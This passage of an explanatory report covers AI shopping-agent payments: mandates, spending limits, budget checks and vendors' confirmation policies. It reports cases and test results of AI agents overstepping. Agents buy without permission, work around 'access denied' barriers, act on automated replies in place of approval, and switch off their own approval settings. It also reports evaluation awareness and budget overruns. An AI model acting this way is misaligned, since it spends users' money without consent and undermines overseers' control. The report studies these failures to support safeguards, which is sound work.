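An issuer handling a dispute may not have the records it needs. It can receive the Payment Mandate, but the list of goods is in the Checkout Mandate, which the agent and the merchant keep. AP2 has no automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate, so in a dispute about shoe size, the issuer would still have to ask the merchant. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the Checkout Mandate or how a card network should weigh it as evidence.

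Mandates also can't help with purchases that bypass the protocol. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the developer has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. A shop that required a mandate would have refused the order because the user never signed one, but a shop that accepts saved cards would ship the shirt, much as Fowler's grocery service delivered his eggs.

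Luitel wants a chain of evidence that links the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits that companies check before each action. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying permission. But as Luitel points out, the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

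### When a better record hurts the user

A clear record of approval won't always help the user. Suppose the user asked for shoes at no more than $120, but the agent drafted a mandate with a $200 maximum to leave room for delivery, and the user approved it. The agent then pays $165. Without the mandate, the user's message would probably be the best evidence of what they allowed, but now the bank can produce a signed permission for up to $200. American and European rules both put the burden of proving authorization on the bank, and the signed mandate would help considerably in meeting it.

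The problem is likely to be common if developers prefer broad permissions. An agent with a narrow mandate will often have to ask the user again or miss a sale, so developers have a commercial reason to suggest a higher maximum and a longer list of shops. Aviv and colleagues also list as a threat an agent that fills in missing conditions instead of asking the user. This can produce the same result without bad intent.

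Mandates are still worth using. The user in case B gains a great deal from one, and honest merchants shouldn't have to pay because nobody recorded what a customer allowed. But it matters who drafts the permission, because the user can argue that the agent wrote the $200 figure and that they only tapped a button. That argument is stronger if the developer's key signed the mandate, and it may work better against the developer than against a bank that relied on the signature.

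Luitel suggests that the developer keep the original request and show the user how it has translated the request into limits. Whoever reviews a dispute could then compare the user's "at most $120" with the $200 in the mandate. Version 0.2 has no standard field for the user's own words, although developers can add their own fields. Including the request would reduce users' privacy, since AP2's designers wanted to keep users' conversations with their agents away from shops and payment companies.

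## Spending limits and where they are enforced

A spending limit is a rule that software enforces by refusing payments that violate it. The rule can restrict the amount, time period, merchant, category or number of purchases. A signed mandate with a $120 maximum doesn't stop an agent from paying $165 unless some company's software checks the payment against the mandate and refuses the payment.

| Limit | Example | What it doesn't stop |
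|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | At most $120 | Ten purchases of $119 |
| Per period | At most $200 a week | One bad purchase for $200 |
| Per merchant | Only three named shops | The wrong product from one of them |
| Per category | Only sporting goods | A tent |
| Number of purchases | Only one | One very expensive purchase |
| Expiry | Until next Monday | Anything bought before then |
| Approval threshold | Ask the user above $100 | Two orders of $60 |

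A purchase that exceeds an approval threshold goes to the user for approval instead of being refused. ChatGPT Wallet and Muse require approval for every purchase, so their threshold is effectively zero.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can express most of these limits, but not always in the form a user would want. Its budget is a total for the whole life of a mandate, so a user who wants to allow $200 a week needs a new mandate each week. A separate condition limits how often the agent may pay, but setting it to "weekly" would block a second grocery order in the same week. The standard payment conditions don't include a category. The limit on the number of purchases is also ambiguous, because it compares the maximum with "current occurrences". If a wallet counts only earlier payments, a maximum of one would allow two purchases.

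### What counts toward a limit

The user in the running-shoe example said that the $120 limit had to include delivery, but many users won't specify this. AP2 compares its limit with the final payment amount, so tax and delivery count if the shop charges them in the same payment. A $110 pair with $12 delivery would exceed the limit. Import duty that a courier collects at the door wouldn't count, because it is a separate payment.

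AP2 also requires the payment to be in the same currency as the limit, so a €50 payment for shoes fails a $120 limit even though €50 is worth less than $120. This is inconvenient but safe, because a system that converts currencies has to choose an exchange rate, and the issuer may later use a different one or add a fee.

Tips are harder to handle because some restaurants and delivery services add them after the issuer has approved the payment, so the final charge can exceed the approved amount. A wallet could allow for a tip by reserving more than the initial price.

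Renewals are the easiest charges to miss. A $15 monthly subscription stays under a $120 per-purchase limit every month but costs $180 a year. A limit on the number of payments or their total would catch it. The safest rule is to count toward the limit everything the purchase commits the user to pay, including renewals the agent has agreed to.

### Where a limit can sit

| Place | Information available there | What it can refuse | What defeats it |
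|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The user's whole request and the pages the agent reads | Anything the model recognizes as wrong | Misreading, prompt injection, a forgotten instruction |
| Software around the model | The basket, the user's settings and the agent's earlier purchases | A checkout that breaks a written rule | Faulty code, or a way to pay that bypasses it |
| Wallet or payment token | Amount, currency, merchant and expiry | Releasing or using the token outside those terms | The wrong item at a permitted price |
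| Issuer | Amount, merchant and category for every payment on the card | Any payment on that card | The wrong item, or another card |
| Blockchain contract | Amount, recipient and earlier transfers | A transfer that breaks the contract's rules | The wrong item, or too generous an allowance |

The model's instructions can include conditions that no payment system can check, such as "nothing made of leather". But the instructions are the least reliable place to set a spending limit, as the overspending in ComboShoppingBench showed.

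Ordinary software around the model can do the arithmetic for a spending limit correctly and check some details of the goods. For example, if the basket has a size field, the software can block payment for the wrong size. But these checks work only if the agent has to pay through that software. An agent with a browser and a card saved in a shop account may be able to bypass it.

The software also has to check the limit before it spends the money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested five common ways to restrain agents that pay for calls to an AI model. All five went over budget in 30 of 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps instead of the amount spent, and the other two acted only after the money was spent. A four-line counter that checked the budget before each call never went over. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how the failure happens but not how often it would happen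 in practice. The test covered model calls rather than shopping, but a shopping agent that totals its spending only after each purchase would have the same problem.

Spending limits are better enforced by the wallet or issuer, because a confused or hijacked agent can't override them there. A $120 card limit blocks the $165 payment in case B, but it doesn't catch the wrong shoe size in case A because the payment data doesn't include the size.

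On a blockchain, the limit can be part of the program that moves the money. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. A contract can restrict which functions an agent may call, which controls the type of action but not necessarily the sum. A token allowance sets how much an approved spender may transfer. A programmable wallet runs its own checks before each payment and can keep a running total or limit how often the agent pays. A contract like this is hard to bypass, but it can't verify that the goods delivered are the right ones.

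### Checking a budget

A per-purchase limit is easy to check because each payment can be judged alone. Simple software makes mistakes with weekly budgets because each check depends on the week's other payments.

Suppose a user gives an agent a weekly budget of $200. The agent is working on two tasks at once, and each requires a $120 purchase. If the agent checks the budget for both tasks before paying for either, both checks will show $200 available.

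| Moment | Without a reservation | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 checks | $200 available | $200 available, reserves $120 |
| Task 2 checks | $200 available | $80 available, refused |
| Task 1 pays | $120 spent | $120 spent |
| Task 2 pays | $240 spent | No payment |

The remedy is to set the money aside during the check. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount already spent, *R* the amount reserved for payments in progress and *p* the price of the next purchase. The purchase may go ahead only if

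*S* + *R* + *p* ≤ *B*.

A sound check has these steps:

1. Read the total, currency and merchant from the shop's signed checkout.
2. Refuse the purchase if it breaks a fixed rule, such as the per-purchase limit, the list of shops or the expiry date.
3. In one indivisible operation, check that *S* + *R* + *p* ≤ *B* and add *p* to *R*. No other task may read or change the budget during this operation.
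4. If *p* is above the approval threshold, ask the user. Release the reservation if the answer is no.
5. Send the payment with a unique number, so that the payment system can recognize a retry and won't pay twice.
6. If the payment succeeds, move *p* from *R* to *S*. If it definitely failed, subtract *p* from *R*. If the result is unknown, leave the reservation in place.

Step 1 matters because an agent might misreport the price. The payment service in *TrustBound* (2026) rejects a signed $200 checkout if a separate claim sent with it gives the price as $1. Its ledger also rejects negative amounts, which would increase the money available.

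The danger in step 3 is well known in payments. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells authorization software, warns that two requests that read the same balance can together exceed a limit. Khan measured a version of this failure by running three tasks at once, each costing 23 units, with a shared budget of 60. Without a lock, all three went ahead and spent 69 units in all 30 runs. With a lock and a reservation, none of the 30 runs exceeded the budget.

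However, Khan's software couldn't know the exact price of a model call beforehand, so it reserved 31 units per task. As a result, only one task could run, although the budget would have covered two. A shopping agent usually knows the total at checkout and can reserve exactly that amount, but it faces the same problem with hotels, tips and anything else whose final price is uncertain.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents going over budget, from 21 software projects. The reports show that the problem recurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because Khan was searching for such failures. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending.

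### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

If a payment service doesn't reply within a minute, a program may treat the payment as failed and return the money to the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how this can let agents exceed a spending limit. A user allows two payments, and two agents get one each. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. The controlling software stops waiting for A and returns its payment to the budget, and B uses it. Then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments when the user allowed only two.

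Their solution is to keep the payment charged to the budget until there is reliable evidence that it succeeded or failed. Waiting isn't evidence. At every moment the following must hold:

issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited.

"In transit" budget is moving between agents, "quarantined" budget covers payments that have been sent but whose results are unknown, and "committed" budget is confirmed as spent. If a payment's result can never be established, the software never reuses that part of the budget. Zhu and Wang proved that this prevents overspending if the gateway and records are reliable, and they found no overspending in tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments.

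If a $120 payment gets stuck, most of a $200 weekly budget may be unavailable for days, even if the shop never charged the card. A user could find this annoying, but it is still better than paying twice, and they can raise the limit if they want the second purchase.

### Sharing a budget among agents

The same problem gets worse when one agent delegates work to others. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks, but together they spend 12.

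When several agents share a budget, one way to enforce the limit is to require every agent to use a single ledger before it pays. The other is to divide the budget into fixed shares, such as $100 for groceries and $100 for clothes. Fixed shares work even when the agents can't communicate, but the clothes agent can't buy a $110 pair of shoes, even if the grocery agent has spent nothing.

Giving each helper agent a copy of the spending limit doesn't cap their combined spending. If a travel agent has permission to spend $500 and passes a "$500 maximum" to three helpers, the helpers can spend $1,500 in total unless something adds up their payments. Zhu and Wang point out that some systems for passing permissions between agents carry such a ceiling but leave the running total to other software. AP2 doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent should pass a mandate to another.

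### The largest possible loss

Let *c* be the per-purchase limit and *n* the number of purchases the agent can make before revocation takes effect. If every payment goes through a sound check, the most the user can lose within one budget period is

min(*B*, *c* × *n*).

With a $200 budget and a $120 limit per purchase, a hijacked agent can take up to $120 in one purchase and up to $200 in two or more. With larger budgets, the loss depends more on how quickly the user notices and the wallet disables the token. Suppose the budget is $1,000, the limit per purchase is $50 and the agent buys something every 10 minutes. If the user notices after an hour and the wallet takes another 20 minutes to disable the token, the agent can make 8 purchases and take at most $400. Without the 20-minute delay, the most it could take would be $300.

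A budget that resets on a fixed day can double the loss. If a $200 weekly budget resets at midnight on Sunday, an agent could spend $200 just before the reset and another $200 just after it. A rolling limit prevents this by counting the previous seven days of spending at every purchase. The formula also leaves out charges that arrive after the check, such as bank fees and late tips.

An agent can also get around a limit by splitting a purchase. If it must ask the user about anything above $100, it can buy a $150 set of equipment as two $75 orders. This may happen unintentionally, because the items come from different sellers or because a $150 order failed and two smaller ones worked. A weekly budget still counts both orders. To enforce the approval threshold, the software should compare the total of all purchases for the same task with $100. AP2 avoids part of the problem because its standard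 rule for lists of goods doesn't let an agent split one list across several checkouts.

A sensible rule for refunds is to return the money to the budget only once the refund arrives, and to keep counting the returned purchase toward any limit on the number of purchases. Restoring the money lets a user who sends back the $110 shoes buy another pair. Counting the purchase limits how often an agent can buy and return things, which can cost the user a lot in postage even when net spending looks low. AP2's budget rule adds each approved amount to a running total and doesn't mention subtracting refunds, so a wallet that applies this rule literally would still count the returned shoes against the budget.

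### Revoking permission

Telling an agent to stop doesn't disable its payment token. The wallet or issuer has to disable it, and whoever processes the payment has to check that the token is still valid. A short expiry period is a useful backup because it works even if the user doesn't notice a problem.

Revoking an agent's authorization can't recall a payment the agent has already sent. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of similar delays in older payment systems. A business using Plaid, a payments company, can cancel a payout only until Plaid submits it to the network. At the City University of New York, someone cashed a check before the university had placed a stop on it. The university had also issued a replacement and never recovered the $544 duplicate payment.

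Replacing a token can also let an agent exceed its budget. If an agent has spent $150 of a $200 budget and the wallet gives it a new token with a $200 limit, the agent can spend $350 in total. Zheng and colleagues therefore require all tokens for the same permission to share a running total. *TrustBound* similarly reserves money that an agent has claimed but may not have spent. If an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget when its permission ends, the $300 stays reserved because some bookings may already be in progress.

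### Wrong payments in a batch

Zheng and colleagues also studied a case in which each payment is within the rules but the combination is wrong. A finance agent controlled by an attacker has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one change of recipient. The payer then decides to send the 12-unit payment to the alternative, but the payment system can't verify this decision in time.

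One way to limit the damage is to cap the total sent to alternative recipients, but the cap must be at least 12 units, or the correct change would fail. The attacker can then send 12 units to the outdated recipient and 4 units to each of the other three alternatives, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the system instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect 12 + 4 = 16 units. No rule could do better without new information, because replacing one of the 4-unit recipients was also an approved plan, and the system can't tell that the payer didn't choose it.

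Limiting the number of changes reduced the worst-case loss by much less in larger tests. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change, the limit cut this loss by 16.23–16.88% with simulated bank transactions and by 10.12–12.52% with amounts from a set of test scenarios. With 760 of the original scenarios kept intact and one change allowed in each, the reduction was 2.69%. In a test with real wallet software and test money, both rules allowed all 37 legitimate plans, and the limit on changes cut the worst-case loss by 13.74%.

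The reduction of a third in the four-payment example is the largest possible for a batch of that size with one change. The two rules do equally well when all amounts are the same or when at least half of the payments can change. These figures describe the worst possible attack, not losses from actual attacks. Still, a limit on the number of payments is easy to add, and it stops an attacker from using up a large budget with many small payments. When the deadline allows, waiting until the system can verify the payer's decision is better still.

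### Permissions that cost nothing

A spending limit doesn't restrict what an agent gets for free. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a rented computer with read-only access. The provider charges the right price but delivers an administrator's credential that also allows access to outside networks. The purchase passes every payment check, but the agent now has permissions the user never meant to give it.

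In another of their examples, the agent uses four aliases to sign up four free AI workers when the user allowed only one. In a third, the provider refunds a purchase but doesn't cancel the credential that came with it, so the agent still has access after the budget is restored.

Their design withholds any resource the agent acquires until separate software has determined what that resource can do. The agent can use it only if the resource's powers, combined with those the agent already has, stay within what the user allowed. In tests covering five types of resource, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further cases using software that starts programs in isolated containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the rules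 work as designed, but not that they cover what agents will meet in practice.

An agent that signs up for a free trial spends nothing at first, but it may create an account, accept terms and leave a card on file for a later charge. A wallet that limits only the amount spent would allow this. The wallet should require separate permission for opening an account or saving a card.

### Limits in products

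A one-time card, such as one from Stripe's Link, works for only one purchase, so no one needs to keep a running total. This suits agents that ask for approval before each purchase. If an agent makes repeated purchases without approval, someone needs to track its spending against a budget.

India has been preparing a system of this type for its Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a national network for instant payments between bank accounts. Apetrei (2026) describes the plan in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. AI agents would make small payments, probably for groceries at first, without approval for each one. The plan builds on two existing tools. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, and Reserve Pay lets a customer block a sum in their account for several later payments.

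Banks currently limit a Reserve Pay block to the equivalent of $105.44 and to 90 days, according to Apetrei, though the sources said this could change for agents. A blocked sum works like the reservation in the budget check, except that the bank sets it aside before the agent starts shopping. If the agent can draw only on that block and can't create another, the user can lose at most about $105.

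Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported on September 11 that the agent system had not launched and was on hold. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, was working out how to protect users and who would be liable when an agent misbehaves.

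## Confirmation rules that developers set today

Developers use the term "confirmation" for a step in which the agent shows the user a specific purchase and waits for a yes or no before buying. The user can then stop a mistake that a spending limit would allow, such as buying $110 shoes in the wrong size under a $120 limit. Whether the agent asks depends on the developer's rules and on how reliably the model follows them.

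### OpenAI's rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, such as staying within agreed bounds and controlling side effects (changes the agent makes in the world, like placing an order). OpenAI also expects a model to fill in the details of a vague request, as long as it carefully controls side effects. A shopping agent can therefore choose between two pairs of blue shoes on its own, but it has much less freedom to place the order.

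The detailed rules are in OpenAI's guidance for developers who build agents on its models. It has three levels of permission:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password, getting past a browser's safety warning |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Confirming a financial transaction, deleting data, sending a message for the user |
| The original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading a file |

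Payments are on the second level, so "buy me running shoes for at most $120" doesn't give the agent enough permission to pay for a pair. The agent has to find the shoes, then ask the user before paying. Taken literally, this requirement rules out human-not-present purchases, even though OpenAI expects users to let agents handle whole purchases eventually.

Under the guidance, the agent should do as much of the task as it safely can and ask for confirmation just before the risky step. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent needs consent before it types a card number into a checkout, unless the user gave narrow, specific consent at the start. One question can cover several risky steps that are about to happen, such as entering the card and placing the order, but not later steps that are still unclear.

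Under OpenAI's guidance, an agent asking for confirmation must explain the action, the risk and how it will use the data or make the change. If it is sharing personal data, it must also name the recipient and the reason. OpenAI doesn't list the details a purchase confirmation needs, such as the size, delivery charge or return policy, so a developer could follow the guidance and still show the user only a shop's name and a total.

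OpenAI tells developers to enforce these rules in their own software as well as in the model's instructions. "The model's request to act is not user permission," it writes. Enforcement in software matters more now that OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, operate a browser by writing code. A single script could fill a basket and pay for it before anyone sees either step, so the developer has to block the payment command until the user agrees.

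### From a trained rule to a written one

OpenAI's first shopping agent, Operator, had to ask the user for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, but not before adding items to a cart. Willison quotes these instructions, which Operator ran on in early 2025, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its early computer-using models. Since March 2026, it has instead trained models to follow whatever confirmation policy is in their instructions, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI writes the part of the policy that covers high-risk actions, and developers can write another part. OpenAI can now correct a bad rule within days, without retraining the model. As of March 2026, it didn't let end users change the policy.

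It's unclear whether a business customer can remove the confirmation question that comes before a purchase. The split between the two parts suggests that OpenAI wants to keep control of high-risk actions, but a developer controls the software around the model and could program it to answer "yes" automatically.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate apps on a user's computer. It asks for permission once per app, and the user can choose "Always allow". OpenAI says only that Codex "may" also ask before sensitive actions. Choosing "Always allow" for a browser lets Codex use it but doesn't mean the user has approved every purchase Codex could make there.

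Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in late September 2026, have their own confirmation policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that early testing found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation, and that a revised policy mitigated them in the scenarios tested, including some in which people told a dot never to ask for permission and to work entirely on its own. A user who says "don't ask me" may therefore still be asked to confirm some actions, but OpenAI doesn't specify which ones.

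Some older descriptions of OpenAI's rules cover discontinued products, such as ChatGPT's agent mode, which asked for confirmation before purchases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Its constitution for Claude, a public document about the character and behaviour it wants from its models, has no fixed list of actions that need approval. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless stops during long tasks but to take special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It isn't obvious that this special care extends to purchases the user can return, such as a pair of shoes.

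When Anthropic introduced a Chrome extension for Claude in August 2025, it said Claude would ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could also choose an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asked fewer questions but some safeguards remained for highly sensitive actions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a model that proposes the next action, such as a click, based on a screenshot. The developer's application then carries out the action. When Google released the model in October 2025, it added a safety check outside the model that could mark a proposed action as needing confirmation. Google's terms required the developer to ask the user before carrying out a marked action. In January 2026, Google announced that its own browser agent in Chrome would pause before making a purchase.

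Meta requires Muse to ask the user before each purchase. When Muse pays through Link, the wallet withholds the card until the user approves, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model alone.

| Agent | Must it ask before every payment? | Can someone switch this off? | What must the user see? | What enforces the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent on an OpenAI model | Yes, under OpenAI's guidance | Developers can adjust the policy, but it's unclear how far for purchases | The action, the risk and how the agent will carry it out | Training, written instructions and the developer's software |
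| ChatGPT Wallet | Yes | No | The items, the total and the card | The wallet |
| Claude in Chrome, as of August 2025 | Yes, by default | Perhaps, in autonomous mode | No published list | The model and the extension |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, as of October 2025 | When Google's safety check requires it | Not by the developer | Mostly up to the developer | A separate check and the developer's software |
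| Muse | Yes | Apparently not | With Link, a request that explains the purchase | Meta's product, plus the wallet when Link pays |

The rules for an ordinary purchase are similar, since nearly all these agents are supposed to ask the user first. The agents differ more in what happens if the model doesn't ask. ChatGPT Wallet has no card to give the agent until the user approves, while a developer's agent with a saved card may have nothing to stop it from buying.

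### How often agents ask

OpenAI published its first figures on Operator's errors in the *Operator System Card* (January 2025). It tested a version without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, and the model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

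A second test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it (its average recall). A few weeks later, it bought Fowler's eggs without asking.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the test with a newer model. Recall rose to 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. The perfect score doesn't show that the model always asks, because it may rest on only about 30 tasks, the average for 607 tasks in 20 categories. With 30 tasks, a model that failed to ask one time in ten would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

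On a revised test in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking also scored 100% on financial transactions and 94% on general confirmations. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the test included.

A harder test, published in September 2026, produced worse results. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools, and made the tasks deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, items that were easy to confuse and complicated permissions. Every task still had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written confirmation policy in the model's instructions and measured how often each model made an unauthorized transaction:

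| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Users get the policy by default, so the right-hand column is closer to what they would experience. The three older models' caution came mostly from the written policy, which removed about four fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions. Without the policy, Astra makes far fewer unauthorized transactions than the older models, which suggests that it learned more of this caution in training, and the policy helps it less. With the policy, the four models have surprisingly similar results.

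OpenAI chose tasks that would cause trouble, so these percentages aren't error rates for everyday shopping. It also doesn't report how many tasks it used or exactly what it counted as an unauthorized transaction. The gap between Astra's 6.8% and 4.3% could be partly chance. But the test does show that a model can do very well when a confirmation is plainly needed and still spend money without permission when the situation is confusing.

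OpenAI also tested whether dots notice when a user's permission changes partway through a task, as when the user in case C calls off the shoe purchase. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed a permission. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do.

Long sequences of tasks were harder. In another test, a dot worked through several related tasks while the limits of its authority changed, often without the user mentioning it. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% did. None of the oversteps was severe, but people will want a household shopping agent to handle far more than twelve tasks.

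### What the tests miss

Recall counts whether the agent asked, but a question can fail to protect the user even when the agent asks it.

An agent's request for confirmation can come too late. For example, an agent might sign up for a free trial to get a discount on a pair of shoes and then ask, "Shall I buy these for $110?" The user can refuse the shoes, but the agent has already started the subscription. A test that checks for a question before the final payment would count this as a success.

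A confirmation question can also misdescribe the purchase. An agent that has misread a menu may ask whether to buy "one pair, size 9, $110" when the basket contains size 8. If the user says yes, the wrong shoes arrive and there is a record that the user approved the purchase. OpenAI's rules require an explanation, but none of its published confirmation scores measures whether the explanation matches the basket. Link has a similar weakness, because the agent writes the request that the user approves. It is safer to show the user a checkout that comes directly from the shop, as in AP2.

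Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary confirmation requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though users would soon stop reading them. OpenAI tracks needless requests in ChatGPT and classes them as a form of deception, but it doesn't combine the two measures into one score for purchases.

Finally, a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, versus 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes a good test score harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that Astra would ask for confirmation less often for real purchases.

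### When the answer is no

A confirmation works only if the agent waits for a real answer and accepts a refusal. The best evidence on this comes from tasks other than shopping. In one OpenAI test, when models hit a barrier during office work, such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had removed the outside controls that might have stopped the models.

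Models were more likely to accept a refusal when it came from a reviewer. OpenAI uses a second model, Auto-review, to block unsafe commands and tell the agent not to try anything similar. After such a refusal, Sol tried again or looked for a loophole in 5% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

An agent that asks for confirmation may still act without receiving it. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81%). But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of those cases its reasoning shows that it had recognized them as automated. A shopping agent that behaved the same way could ask the user to approve a purchase, get an out-of-office reply and place the order.

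An agent might even change the approval setting. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Such cases were rare, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour of any kind by Astra in the 54,218 tasks, less than half as many as for Sol. Even so, an agent that can spend money shouldn't be able to change the setting that requires it to ask for approval.

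Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports similar behaviour on real websites, where Claude took actions that nobody intended. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but rather than rely on further training alone, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

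Developers of shopping agents have reason to be equally cautious. A rule that an agent must ask before buying is another obstacle to completing the purchase. Training has made models much more likely to follow such rules, but they don't follow them reliably enough for training to be the only safeguard.

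## When a model should be trained to ask before buying

Most developers have their agents ask the user before every payment. That rule is easy to state and test, but it treats a T-shirt the user can return the same as a flight they can't cancel. Each question takes the user's time and attention, and it prevents a loss only if the user notices what is wrong with the purchase.

### A rule for one purchase

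Let *p* be the chance that the purchase is wrong, *d* the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, *L* the loss the user can't recover, and *c* the cost of the interruption. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user stops a share *d* of the mistakes, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but every purchase now costs *c* as well. Asking pays when

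*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.5 and *c* = $1. If a shop gives no refunds on a $110 pair of running shoes, asking saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $110 = $2.75 on average, so the agent should ask. If the shop takes returns and sending the shoes back costs $8, asking saves only $0.20 on average, so the agent should buy them and report the purchase. With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever the user could lose more than $40 with no way to recover it.

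The report matters because the loss is $8 only if the user spots the mistake before the return period ends. A user will notice that shoes are the wrong size but may not notice that they were overpriced. The rule also leaves out the chance that the shoes sell out while the agent waits for an answer, which a developer can add to *c*.

The inequality is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents make this calculation themselves. The agent lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, imagines the answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its choice. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and vague shopping requests, this method matched or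 beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### How little anyone knows about the numbers

No developer has published *p* for live purchases, and test results vary widely. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports that agents built on freely downloadable models filled the basket exactly right in 30–57% of tasks, which would put *p* between 0.43 and 0.70. The best commercial agents probably do much better on a request for one pair of shoes. But if *p* were 0.5, asking about the returnable pair would save $2, so the agent should ask about that one too.

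The $1 cost of an interruption is also a guess. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated assistant. That is about 8 seconds per action, or 5 cents for someone who values their time at $25 an hour. The rest of the $1 has to come from the annoyance of being distracted from something else. If *c* is only 5 cents, the model should ask even before buying the returnable shoes.

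### Approval fatigue

The weakest number is *d*, partly because asking often can lower it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

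Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the permission request gave the user too little information. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research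 from 2010 and 2012 in which people clicked through consent boxes that looked familiar and few understood the permission screens on their phones.

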